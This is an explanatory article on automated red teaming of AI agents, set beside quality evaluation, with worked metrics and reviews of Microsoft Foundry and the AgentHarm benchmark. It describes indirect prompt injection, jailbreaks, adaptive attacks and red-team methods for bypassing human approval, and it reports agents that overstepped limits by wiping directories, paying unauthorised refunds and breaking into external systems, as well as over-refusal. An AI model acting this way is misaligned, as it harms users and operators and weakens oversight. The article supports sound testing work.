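# Automated red teaming of deployed AI agents and its relation to quality evaluation

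## What is tested, and what the two kinds of evaluation ask

In automated red teaming, software generates attacks on an AI system, runs them and scores the results. The attacking software is usually a language model. The tester wants to know whether the system will leak data, take an action its operator has forbidden or help someone cause harm. Quality evaluation measures whether the same system gives ordinary, cooperative users readable, well-founded answers and finishes the tasks they give it. Both kinds of test produce similar-looking percentages, but the percentages measure different things.

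The systems tested are agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, files, browsers or payment systems. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools. It covers only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. A deployed agent is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards. A model that can do little damage with read-only access to a calendar can do a great deal with a payment tool. For that reason, *Red teaming*, a guide from the agent-building software kit Strands Agents, advises testers to attack the real agent with its tools attached. Some failures, such as sending private data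 to an outside address, cannot occur without them.

### The record of what an agent did

A tester can score most chatbot conversations from the text alone, but an agent's text may be wrong about what happened. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that tells the customer the flight is booked. The outcome that matters is whether a reservation exists in the database.

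The scored record therefore has to include actions. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents in working computer environments, defines an agent's trajectory as the ordered sequence of user queries, tool calls with their arguments, tool results and replies. The framework adds observations from the machine itself, such as changed files and network connections. Noting only that the agent called a certain tool would not be enough, because that omits the reasoning before the call and the effect after it.

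Many quality tests compare only the end state of the environment with the state a correct run would have produced. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that this accepts every route to the right result, but overlooks properties of the route such as efficiency and the quality of the interaction. End-state checks miss even more in safety testing. An agent that reads another customer's passport number and repeats it in a reply has leaked data without changing the database.

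### Three sources of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the risks of Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser, by who or what goes wrong. The user might ask for something harmful, a website might be hostile, or the model might make a harmful mistake. A tester looks for something different in each case.

Misuse means that a user deliberately gets the agent to help with harm. The tester plays that user, asking outright or through a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to get a model to do what its instructions forbid. The tester then checks whether the agent refused and, if it did not, how much of the task it carried out. OpenAI's agent Operator refused 97% of the illicit-activity tasks in the company's internal set, but its caution also led it to refuse legitimate requests. On OpenAI's standard test for this over-refusal, where a higher score is better, Operator scored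 55% and the chat model GPT-4o scored 90%.

A **malicious third party** can attack an innocent user's agent by planting instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. This is called indirect prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker needs no access to the conversation, only the ability to place text somewhere the agent will look. To test for this, the tester gives the agent a legitimate task, plants instructions in content it will read along the way, and checks whether it carried them out. It is also worth checking whether the user still got what they asked for.

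An agent can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI ran Operator, before adding safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling everyday use and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking the user to confirm before consequential actions cut the risk by about 90%. Here the tester gives the agent ordinary tasks and looks for unsafe actions, meaning tool calls or omissions that cause harm or break a rule.

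Newer agents still make errors of this kind. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wiped some users' home directories while running with full access and no sandbox. According to The Decoder, OpenAI called this "an honest mistake" and extremely rare. OpenAI had already written in the model's system card that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor, though at low absolute rates. OpenAI reported that the later GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injection better, took fewer destructive actions, and handled harmful requests more safely.

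The sources in this list are not cleanly separated. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* presents 300 tasks in which the user's instructions are harmless and the danger comes from the surrounding context or from how the agent executes them. It reports success rates above 90% for these "unintended attack conditions", even against safety-trained models. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* applies automated search to benign inputs and finds hundreds of harmful unintended behaviours, so testers can also use red-teaming methods to look for accidents. CAISI divides the field differently, adding models with deliberately placed backdoors and leaving out the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

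### The red-teaming loop

Red teaming of language models was at first largely manual, with people typing provocations and reading the replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to generate questions for another and a classifier to flag offensive answers. The target, a 280-billion-parameter chatbot built on DeepMind's Gopher, gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the half a million generated questions (3.7%).

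The researchers then trained the questioner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for drawing offensive replies, and its success rate passed 40%. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had settled on one theme that worked. Designers of automated attackers have since had to trade success rate against breadth of search. Some later systems also revise their prompts within a single attack. In PAIR, which *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) places in this line of work, an attacker model repeatedly refines its prompt against the target. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained for the job at large scale.

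A hypothetical travel company can illustrate the current procedure. Its agent can look up bookings, change flights and refund up to $100 without staff approval.

1. **Threat model.** The tester states who attacks, what they can reach and know, and what counts as success. One threat model for the travel company is an outsider who can publish a hotel review that the agent will read, who cannot see the agent's instructions, and who can post as many reviews as they like.
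2. **Attack goal.** Each goal has to be concrete enough to check, for instance a refund above $100. Strands Agents uses almost exactly this example for the category it calls excessive agency, a tool call beyond the agent's authority.
3. **Attack generation.** An attacker model writes candidate attacks, often starting from known examples.
4. **Run.** Software sends each attack to a fresh copy of the agent, with imitation bookings and money, and saves the trajectory.
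5. **Scoring.** Program code can check some goals directly, such as whether the refund table has gained an entry above the limit. For the rest the tester uses a judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs or actions.
6. **Revision.** The attacker uses the result to write the next attempt. When the attempts run out, the developers repair what they can and the tester starts again.

Generation needs some pressure towards variety, or it repeats the "invisible" episode. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats red teaming as a search for the most serious failures within a fixed number of prompts, while keeping the prompts diverse and covering every threat category. On the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the system found 47 validated vulnerabilities, while human experts with the same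 budget found 12. The paper's measure of coverage is odd, though. It counts a category as covered only when an attack in it succeeds, so a target with no weakness in one category could never reach full coverage. A more useful measure is how much of a defined set of techniques or failure types the tester has explored, whatever the result.

The scoring method alone can determine the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data and gave them to three models. A scorer that counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success found 144 successes in 150 cases. A language-model judge that also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing found 4. The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

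An adaptive attack, unlike a fixed list of attacks, is revised in response to how the target behaves. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing injection attack succeeded in 11% of attempts against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model, and the strongest of these succeeded in 81% of attempts on tasks they had held back from development. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested harmful requests from malicious users. Plainly worded requests never succeeded on its workflow tasks with any model tested, but the same kind of request was highly effective after a red-teaming agent reworked it. An agent that resists every attack on a fixed list may do so only because its developers have seen the list.

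### The quality-evaluation loop

Quality evaluation follows a similar cycle but starts with tasks that represent what users want. Anthropic's guide suggests that 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures are enough to begin with. For the travel company, the tasks would include changing a date, explaining a baggage rule and cancelling a booking within the permitted period. Each task needs a description clear enough that two experts would agree on whether a run had passed.

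A cooperative user then presents the task. In conversational tests, a second language model often plays this user, giving the booking number when asked and otherwise behaving like a customer who wants the problem solved. The tester runs each task several times because an agent given identical input may pass one run and fail the next.

Grading usually combines two methods. Code checks the end state, such as whether a new reservation exists. A judge with a rubric, a written list of criteria, scores what code cannot easily measure, such as tone or whether the reply matches the company's policy. Anthropic's example of a customer refund uses both, along with a check that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. This check is a safety rule inside a quality test, so the two kinds of evaluation can overlap even when different teams run them.

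Finally, the tester averages the scores, changes the agent and repeats the run to see whether the average has moved. If a capable agent fails a quality evaluation task in 100 trials out of 100, Anthropic advises suspecting a fault in the task. In red teaming, the tester cannot tell from 100 failed attacks alone whether the agent is sound or the attacker is weak.

Graders also reflect a judgment about whose interests count. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that benefited the customer. Anthropic regards this as a better solution than the expected one, but an airline might well count it as a breach.

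### Average use, the worst case and the attacker's budget

A quality score estimates average performance, and the estimate becomes more precise as the tester runs more tasks, provided they are drawn fairly from typical use. A red teamer searches for the worst case, an attack that works even if most others fail. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search doesn't rule one out, because a longer search might have found it. The result therefore depends on how many attempts the red teamer can make.

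The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that reach their goal. Suppose a test has n scenarios, each pairing an attack goal with a situation, and the attacker makes m attempts at each. There are then three common ways of counting:

ASR per attempt = successful attempts ÷ (n × m)

ASR per scenario = scenarios counted as broken ÷ n

ASR@k = scenarios broken at least once within k attempts ÷ n

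ASR per scenario needs a rule for scenarios where some attempts succeed and others fail. Under ASR@k, a scenario counts as broken if any of its k attempts succeeds. All three figures are the same with one attempt per scenario, but they can diverge quickly with more. For example, if each of ten scenarios is attempted ten times and breaks exactly once, the ASR per attempt is 10% and ASR@10 is 100%. If one scenario breaks all ten times and the others never break, both are 10%.

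For a single scenario in which each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts (p = 0.01). Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, although the attack itself has not improved. In real scenarios, the success rate rises more slowly with repetition because some scenarios are harder than others. When CAISI repeated attacks on five injection tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. A handful of repetitions would have brought it close to 100% if every task had been equally easy at 57%, but some were much harder to hijack than others.

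Confusing these counts can produce a false ranking. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The newer method was allowed 392 sampled responses per request, and the older method was allowed one. They also sent harmful requests to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies more random. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once, so an attack that reports its best result out of 50 should score higher than that.

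One remedy is to publish the whole curve. *Fair ASR* (2026) fixes a shared budget of calls to the target and plots the success rate at every budget up to it. The curve for a fixed list of prompts, each tried once, goes flat when the list runs out, while the curve for an attacker that keeps revising its prompts can keep rising. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat in 2026, show why a single point is not enough. When the agent operated a graphical interface without safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, it was zero throughout. Newer models have improved on this, and Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt-injection benchmark.

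Quality evaluators use the same arithmetic under other names. They write pass@k for the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k trials, and pass^k for the chance that it succeeds every time. An agent that completes a task in 75% of trials will complete it three times in a row only about 42% of the time. ASR@k is pass@k with the attacker's successes counted instead of the agent's. A defender facing repeated attacks needs the equivalent of pass^k, because the agent must resist every attack, and that becomes less likely with each attempt.

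### One run, three scores

In the travel company example, a customer asks the agent to move a flight to Lisbon from Tuesday to Thursday. The agent makes the change but also refunds the $480 fare, although the customer did not ask for a refund and the limit is $100. In its reply, the agent thanks the customer, gives the new departure time and booking reference, and explains when the refund will arrive.

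Coherence is how logically ordered and readable a response is, regardless of whether it is true or safe. This reply scores 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Whether the run completed the task depends on the grader. It passes a check for a Thursday reservation, but the stray refund makes it fail a comparison of the whole database with the correct end state. The run fails on safety. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, scores completion and safety separately, recording whether the agent met the authorised objective and whether it proposed or carried out a forbidden side effect. If the reservation check alone decides completion, this run did both.

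Nobody attacked the agent here, so the refund would not count towards any attack success rate. The agent could also have refunded the same $480 because the customer talked it into doing so, or because it followed instructions planted in a hotel review. Each case would need a different fix, even though the entry in the accounts would be the same.

In a second run, the agent moves the flight correctly and changes nothing else, but its reply gives the date twice, breaks off mid-sentence and puts the greeting at the end. Coherence drops to 1, but the run passes on completion and safety. In a third run, the agent politely and clearly declines to change the booking, which is over-refusal. The table uses the narrower completion check. Its last column is the mean of the scores, with coherence converted to a scale from 0 to 1, each pass counted as 1 and each fail as 0.

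| Run | Coherence (1–5) | Task completion | Safety | Mean (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent reply, unauthorised refund | 5 | Pass | Fail | 0.67 |
| Garbled reply, correct change | 1 | Pass | Pass | 0.67 |
| Fluent refusal, no change | 5 | Fail | Pass | 0.67 |

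## Microsoft Foundry: attack scans and quality scores on one platform

Microsoft Foundry, a platform where companies build, test and run agents, offers both kinds of evaluation. Its AI Red Teaming Agent attacks a customer's agent and reports an attack success rate, while separate evaluators score the agent's ordinary work, including its coherence. The travel company could run both on its booking agent and still miss some unsafe actions, partly because the attack scans and the quality evaluators cover different tools.

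### How a scan works

The AI Red Teaming Agent is a scanning service, despite its name. Microsoft (2025) released it as a public preview in April 2025 and added tests designed for agents in November. The service takes its attack methods from PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), Microsoft's open-source framework for red teaming AI systems. Microsoft recommends running scans when choosing a model, during development, before release and on a schedule afterwards.

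A scan starts from seed objectives, each describing something an attacker wants from the system. Microsoft supplies them for risk categories such as violent content, copyrighted material and insecure code. For prohibited actions, the platform instead drafts a list of things the agent should not do, based on its tools, and the customer has to confirm or edit the list. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*, the scan uses the confirmed list to generate attacks and to judge the agent's behaviour. If the travel company leaves its $100 refund limit off the list, nothing directs the scan to test that limit or count a breach of it.

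PyRIT then transforms the attacks, because a safety-trained model will usually refuse a plainly worded harmful request. Most of the 24 strategies that Microsoft lists disguise the text, for instance with a cipher or look-alike characters. Others reword the request, add a jailbreak, plant instructions in a tool's output or spread the attack over several turns. The disguises stay the same however the agent responds, so a scan that uses only disguises is closer to a fixed list than to an adaptive attack.

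PyRIT alone would not be enough to test an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that the framework does not natively model an agent's state, permissions or use of tools. If a PyRIT test persuades a model to behave like an administrator, that shows the model accepted the role, but not that any real system would have granted it administrator access. Foundry fills part of this gap with mock tools and scorers that read tool calls.

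Customers can scan a model from their own computers, but the tests specific to agents run only in Microsoft's cloud. The scan sends its attacks to the agent, and evaluators score each pair of attack and response. Microsoft calculates the attack success rate as the share of attempts that succeed. A scorecard breaks the results down by attack technique and risk category.

Microsoft redacts harmful inputs from cloud scan results so that developers and other staff do not have to read them. It also tells customers to review the results for false positives before acting on them. The redaction must make that review harder, since the reviewer has to judge a reply without seeing the attack that produced it.

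*Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK* (Fox, 2025) reports a small scan of a shopping assistant that answered questions from a product database, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, no attacks succeeded, but a content filter blocked many of them, so the result reflects both the model and the filter. With Llama 3.1 8B, 2% of attacks succeeded, and with the small model Hermes 3, 7 of 56 did (12.5%). These models are old, but the breakdown for Hermes 3 is still useful for understanding the attack success rate.

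Simple disguises worked in 2 of 24 attempts on Hermes 3, rewording worked in 2 of 16, and the two combined worked in 3 of 16. If Fox had left out the simple disguises, the success rate would have been 5 of 32, or 15.6%. A team can therefore lower its attack success rate just by adding attacks that rarely work. Some of the category figures also come from very few attempts. None of the 16 hate-related attacks succeeded, but an assistant that failed against 17% of such attacks would still block all 16 about one time in twenty, even if the attempts were independent.

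Whether an attack counts as successful also depends on the judge's standard. In reply to a disguised question about making a weapon, the assistant recommended a satellite navigation device and then said it was unsuitable. The judge counted this as a successful attack, and Fox attributes that verdict to how hard the model tried to answer. Nguyen and colleagues' stricter scorer, which checked whether an answer was specific and convincing, would probably have rejected this one.

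### Risks that only agents pose

For agents, the scan also tests how they use their tools. Microsoft sets different rules for different groups of actions. Prohibited actions, such as facial recognition and social scoring, are never allowed. High-risk actions, such as financial transactions and medical decisions, need a person's confirmation. Irreversible actions, such as deleting files, need disclosure and confirmation.

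An attack succeeds if the agent breaks the policy that the customer approved. The evaluator checks the agent's tool calls as well as its reply. For example, a travel company's refund above $100 would fit the high-risk group, so paying it would break the policy unless staff had confirmed it first. Microsoft calls its default list illustrative and leaves legal compliance to the customer, but strongly recommends keeping the entries that come from regulation.

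The test for sensitive data leakage uses invented records. Microsoft (2025) describes imitation versions of its own cloud services, including a search index, a database and a store for passwords and keys. The scan requests sensitive data from the agent, either directly or under a pretext such as needing sample account numbers. It then searches the output for text formatted like sensitive data.

This scorer does not distinguish real records from made-up ones, so an agent that invents a bank account number fails the test. That is a false alarm if the test is meant to detect whether the agent exposed stored data. Format matching should work well for card numbers but would probably miss a leak in ordinary prose, such as a remark that a named passenger cancelled because of surgery.

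Foundry offers indirect prompt injection as an attack strategy that customers can combine with these risks. The scan pairs a harmless user request with an imitation tool result, such as an email or document, that contains an attack. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the planted instruction, for example by leaking personal data or taking a prohibited action. An agent that ignores the instruction but also abandons the user's request can still pass on both risks. AgentDojo, a research benchmark covered later, measures in the same run whether the agent is hijacked and whether it completes the user's task.

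### Which quality evaluators could catch an unsafe action

Most of Foundry's quality evaluators use a language model as the judge. The coherence evaluator gives its judge the user's query and the response, and the judge returns a score from 1 to 5. A score of 3 or more passes by default. The evaluator supports only English, and its scores may be unreliable for replies shorter than about 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

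Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* recommends passing only the plain text of the reply to the coherence judge. Tool-call accuracy and several other measures need the structured record, including tool calls and results. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* covers groundedness, which measures whether a reply keeps to its source material. The table applies four evaluators to the earlier run in which the travel agent changed a flight correctly but also paid an unrequested $480 refund. The last column is inferred from what each judge receives and has to assess.

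| Evaluator | What the judge receives | Score | Could it catch the refund? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Query and text of the reply | 1–5, pass at 3 | No |
| Groundedness | Reply and source material, which can include tool results | 1–5, pass at 3 | No, but it could catch a false statement about the refund |
| Intent resolution | Query and response | 1–5, pass at 3 in Microsoft's example | Unlikely, because the agent understood the request |
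| Tool-call accuracy | Query, tool definitions, and the response or tool calls | 1–5, pass at a set threshold | Yes, as an unnecessary call |

Tool-call accuracy can catch this refund because nobody asked for it. If the customer had demanded the $480, the call would have matched the request and its parameters would have been correct. The judge could then flag the refund only if its input included the $100 limit. Microsoft makes the agent's instructions an optional input to this evaluator, so the result depends on how the tester sets it up.

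Another evaluator, task navigation efficiency, compares the agent's steps with an expected sequence. If the expected steps are to find the booking and change the flight, the strictest setting fails the run because of the extra refund. The two looser settings allow extra steps, so they pass it. The evaluator also reports precision, the share of the agent's steps that belong in the expected sequence, which here would be 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Under the looser settings, a tester who checks only whether the run passed would miss the extra refund.

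The scores also run in opposite directions. A higher score is better for coherence, where the maximum is 5, but worse for harmful content, which Microsoft rates from 0 to 7 and passes by default at 3 or below. For agents, Microsoft recommends combining tool-call accuracy, task adherence and intent resolution with content-safety checks, which look for hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm-related material. A politely worded refund contains none of these, so catching it depends mostly on tool-call accuracy and task adherence.

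The scans and the quality evaluators also support different tools. The agent evaluators support functions that customers define themselves, while the scanning documentation of December 2025 lists function calls as unsupported. If the travel company wrote its own refund function, it could score how well the agent uses that function, but the scan as documented could not test attacks on it. The scan does include a mock version of Azure AI Search, but Microsoft advises against using tool-call accuracy on conversations that include that search tool.

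### Task adherence belongs to both kinds of test

Microsoft lists task adherence both as an agent-only risk in its red-teaming scans and as a quality evaluator. The code examples for both uses call the same evaluator. The evaluation tool in Microsoft's framework for building agents runs task adherence, relevance and coherence by default.

In a scan, task adherence covers whether the agent achieved the user's goal, obeyed the rules, and followed the right procedure. The rules can include safety and privacy limits, but also the format of the output. The result is a single pass or fail. In the documentation for quality evaluation, task adherence focuses on rules and procedures, and a separate evaluator called task completion checks whether the agent delivered what the user wanted.

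A single verdict can hide the differences between the three travel-company runs. The agent that paid the unauthorised refund should fail because it broke a rule. The agent that politely declined to change the booking should also fail, because it did not achieve the goal. An over-cautious agent like this could therefore raise its own "attack success rate" in a red-teaming scan. The agent with the garbled reply made the correct change, so its result would depend on whether its instructions included rules about presentation.

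Suppose 10 of 100 task-adherence tests fail, two because of unauthorised payments, three because of formatting errors and five because of unnecessary refusals. The reported rate is 10%, but the agent took an unsafe action in only 2% of the tests. Making the agent refuse more readily might prevent the two payments but cause more unnecessary refusals. The evaluator gives a reason with each verdict, and a team would need to sort the failures by reason before using the rate as a measure of safety.

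Microsoft hosts the models that score its safety categories, but the customer chooses the model that judges task adherence, so one scan can mix verdicts from different models. If the customer chooses the model that the agent runs on, the same model will produce and judge the agent's output.

In June 2026, Microsoft announced Rubric, an evaluator that writes quality criteria for a particular agent and combines them into a weighted score (Microsoft, 2026). Rubric's results appear on the same scorecard as those of the existing safety and quality evaluators, which makes them easier to compare. But a weighted score can hide an unauthorised refund, as the averages did in the travel-company example.

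### The documented limits, and which still hold

The scan uses only synthetic data, which Microsoft warns does not represent real-world data. The imitation tools can return data, such as a fake hotel review containing an attack on the travel agent, but cannot imitate actions, such as paying a refund. In May 2026, Microsoft still described the cloud environment as "minimally sandboxed". In June, the evaluators for prohibited actions and data leakage were still in preview, and Microsoft advises against using preview features in production.

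Microsoft's overview also describes the tests for prohibited actions and data leakage as single-turn and English-only, but its example of a prohibited-actions scan sets the number of turns to five. That setting appeared in the November 2025 announcement and remained in the May 2026 instructions. It may affect only the multi-turn strategies, or the stated limit may be out of date. Customers can check whether a particular scan was single-turn by counting the turns in its saved results.

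It is harder to confirm which tools the scan supports in late 2026. In December 2025, it did not support browser automation, agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, calls to connected agents, tools from outside Azure, or agents hosted elsewhere. According to the May 2026 instructions, it still accepted only two types of Foundry agent, those defined by a prompt and those packaged in a container. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, announced that browser automation had become generally available in October 2026. Customers can therefore use browser automation in production, but it is unclear whether the scan now covers it.

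Judge errors are a more lasting problem. Microsoft says its scans use generative models to score attacks, that results can vary between runs, and that false positives are always possible. False negatives may matter more to a release decision, because a team is more likely to review reported failures than passes. Testers can estimate a judge's error rate and correct for it, as the section on release decisions explains.

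Microsoft also notes that a scan includes an "adversarial population" but no "observational population", meaning that it samples attacks but not ordinary use. If 5% of attacks succeed and one conversation in 1,000 is an attack like those in the scan, about 5 conversations in 100,000 will end in harm. If one in ten is an attack, about 500 will. The scan estimates the 5% but not how often attacks occur, and real attackers may choose more effective attacks than the scan did.

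This limit also affects how accidents can be measured. A natural way would be to run the prohibited-actions evaluator on saved records of ordinary conversations, but as of June 2026, Microsoft supported that evaluator and the data-leakage evaluator only for live agent targets, not saved datasets. Task adherence partly fills the gap because its prompts include representative cases as well as attacks, but its scores have the mixed meaning described above.

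### Testing in a separate environment

Microsoft advises customers to scan agents in a "purple environment", which is separate from production but has similar resources. For the travel company, this means a copy of the booking system with the same permissions and approval rules but invented customers. The agent's tools work, but the payment service moves no real money, even if an attack on the refund tool succeeds.

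Separation has to cover everything the agent can reach. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real external systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet. Foundry gives each session of the agents it hosts its own sandbox, but this would not by itself prevent such an accident, because an agent with its own files and memory can still cause harm outside the sandbox if it has a live password or an open network connection.

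Microsoft limits the scan's attacks to avoid real-world effects, because the scan's environment is not completely isolated. A low attack success rate may partly reflect these limits. A company with a better-isolated copy of its systems could safely try attacks that the standard scan avoids, and might find more vulnerabilities.

### What Microsoft's red team found in a year

Microsoft also has a human red team that attacks deployed agent systems. In April 2025 the team published a taxonomy of the ways such systems fail, based largely on interviews and threat modelling. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) presents version 2, which draws on a further 12 months of red-teaming engagements. It adds seven types of failure, including attacks through plug-ins, deception between agents, and visual attacks on agents that operate a screen.

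The team's most consistent exploit was bypassing human approval. Sometimes they wore people down with repeated requests until approval became a habit. Sometimes they exploited systems in which the agent asked for approval probabilistically rather than every time. They also broke harmful actions into steps that each looked too minor to need review.

Several attacks began with outside content and led to stolen data or access to further systems, with no human involvement after the agent had started. Many of the most damaging attacks required first learning about the agent's tools or internal design, which the red teamers could often do just by asking. Such a disclosure might only be embarrassing in a chatbot, but with an agent, an attacker can use it to choose which tool to target next.

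Microsoft describes these frequencies in words such as "very high" and gives no counts, so they cannot be compared with a scan's percentages. The table instead compares the types of failure with what a scan covers. Its answers are inferences from the scope stated in the scan's documentation.

| Failure found by the red team | Would a scan find it? |
|---|---|
| Agent takes a high-risk action without asking | Yes, if the tool is supported and the action is on the customer's list |
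| People approve requests out of fatigue | No, because the test concerns the agent's behaviour and not the approver's |
| Small steps add up to a harmful action | Possibly, with multi-turn attacks |
| Agent obeys instructions in an email or document | Yes, for supported tools |
| Planted instructions stay in memory and take effect in a later session | Unlikely, because the scan scores the immediate response |
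| Agent reveals its tools or internal design | Only if the customer's policy forbids it |
| One agent deceives another about its permissions | No, if connected agents remain unsupported |
| Visual content misleads an agent operating a screen | No, because the scan is text-only |

A scan is best at finding the first step of a multi-step attack. Suppose one attack gets the travel agent to list its tools, and another uses that list to plant an instruction in a hotel review. A scan that scores each attack separately could record the first as harmless and run the second without the tool list. Both would then count as failed, although together they might produce an unauthorised refund. For this reason, Microsoft's red team recommends testing multi-step attacks across complete tasks.

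Repeating a scan would help detect an agent that only sometimes fails to request approval. If the failure occurs in 2% of attempts, fifty independent attempts have a 64% chance of exposing it. The red team recommends making the approval request deterministic, so that it no longer depends on the model. The travel company's payment software could block any refund above $100 that lacks a recorded approval, and an ordinary software test could check that rule without a language model as judge.

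The red team also recommends writing approval requests from the underlying tool calls, because an attacker could influence the agent's description of its next action. An employee would then see the amount and recipient that the payment system will process. Approval fatigue would remain, and the red team suggests watching for unusual numbers of requests and reserving the strictest approvals for actions that are hard to reverse.

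## AgentHarm: testing whether users can misuse an agent

A Foundry scan records each attack as a success or a failure, so it does not show how much of a harmful task the agent finished. This matters when the attacker is the user, because someone who talks an agent into running a scam gains little if the agent writes to the wrong people. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that measures both whether an agent agrees to a harmful task and how well it carries the task out. The team came mainly from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute.

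### Harmful tasks and their benign twins

AgentHarm has 110 base tasks, ten in each of 11 categories that include fraud, cybercrime, harassment and disinformation. Every request is openly malicious and needs two to eight different tools. Each base task has four versions, with detailed or open-ended wording and with or without a hint about the first tool, which makes 440 tasks. The team keeps 30% of them private so that developers cannot train on them.

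The 104 tools are simulated. The search tool returns prepared results, and the email tool reports a message as sent without sending anything. If the agent gets a file name wrong, it receives an error and can try again.

In one fraud task, the user asks the agent to find a forger and order a false passport. Code checks whether the agent called the expected tools, used them in the right order and emailed the right address. A language-model judge decides only whether the email asks for the passport. Each check the agent passes adds partial credit to its harm score for the task. A separate judge looks for refusals in all the agent's messages, because an agent sometimes refuses after several tool calls.

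Each harmful task also has a benign version on the same topic. In the benign version of the passport task, the user wants to report a lost passport to a consulate. The benign tasks show how capable the agent is when it has no reason to refuse, and whether it refuses legitimate requests.

### Separating willingness from ability

A low harm score can mean that the agent refused or that it tried and failed. AgentHarm therefore reports the refusal rate and the harm score among non-refused tasks as well. If refused tasks earned nothing, the three numbers would fit together exactly:

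harm score = (1 − refusal rate) × harm score among non-refused tasks

GPT-4o refused 48.9% of tasks and scored 90.1% on the rest. If every refused task had scored zero, its overall harm score would have been 46.0%. The actual score was 48.4%, probably because an agent can earn some credit before it refuses.

The table gives results from 2024 on the public test set, in percent. In cells with an arrow, the first number is for plain requests and the second is for the same requests with a jailbreak. The team took a fixed jailbreak template written for chatbots, adapted it using mainly one task, and tried it once per request.

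| Model | Refusal rate | Harm score | Harm score, non-refused | Benign score, non-refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8 → 0.4 | 62.2 → 62.0 | 62.7 → 61.9 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0 → 2.3 | 62.5 → 68.8 | 77.5 → 69.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o | 48.9 → 13.6 | 48.4 → 72.7 | 90.1 → 84.2 | 89.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2 → 16.7 | 13.5 → 68.7 | 91.0 → 81.9 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2 → 92.0 | 4.3 → 4.3 | 33.2 → 41.5 | 38.6 |

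GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini have almost the same harm score on plain requests, but for different reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed to nearly every task and did them badly, while GPT-4o mini refused about a fifth of the tasks and did the others better. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, likewise reports similar expected harm for GPT-3.5 (69.6) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (69.0), although DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of its answers and the ones it gave were more harmful.

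GPT-3.5 Turbo lost points on AgentHarm because it invented tool parameters, called tools in parallel when one depended on another, and contacted one person when the task required several. Foundry's tool-call accuracy evaluator is meant to catch such errors in ordinary work. Fixing them makes the agent more useful to both honest users and criminals, so developers need to rerun the misuse test after improving the agent's tool use, even if they haven't changed how it refuses requests.

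The jailbreak made the model more willing to do harmful tasks and left its ability mostly intact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 16.7%, and it then performed the harmful tasks about as well as the benign ones. By contrast, some jailbreaks make a model compliant but incompetent. Repeated attempts helped the attacker further. In a separate run with more random sampling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored an average of 65.1% with the template, and 79.7% when only the best of five attempts at each task counted.

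The harm score among non-refused tasks is unreliable for a model that refuses often, because few tasks count toward it. On plain requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 91.0% on the public test set, based on about 39 of 264 tasks, but 37.4% on the private set, based on about 35 of 132. With the jailbreak, when most tasks count, the scores are 81.9% and 80.7%. The benign twins are a better guide to a cautious model's ability.

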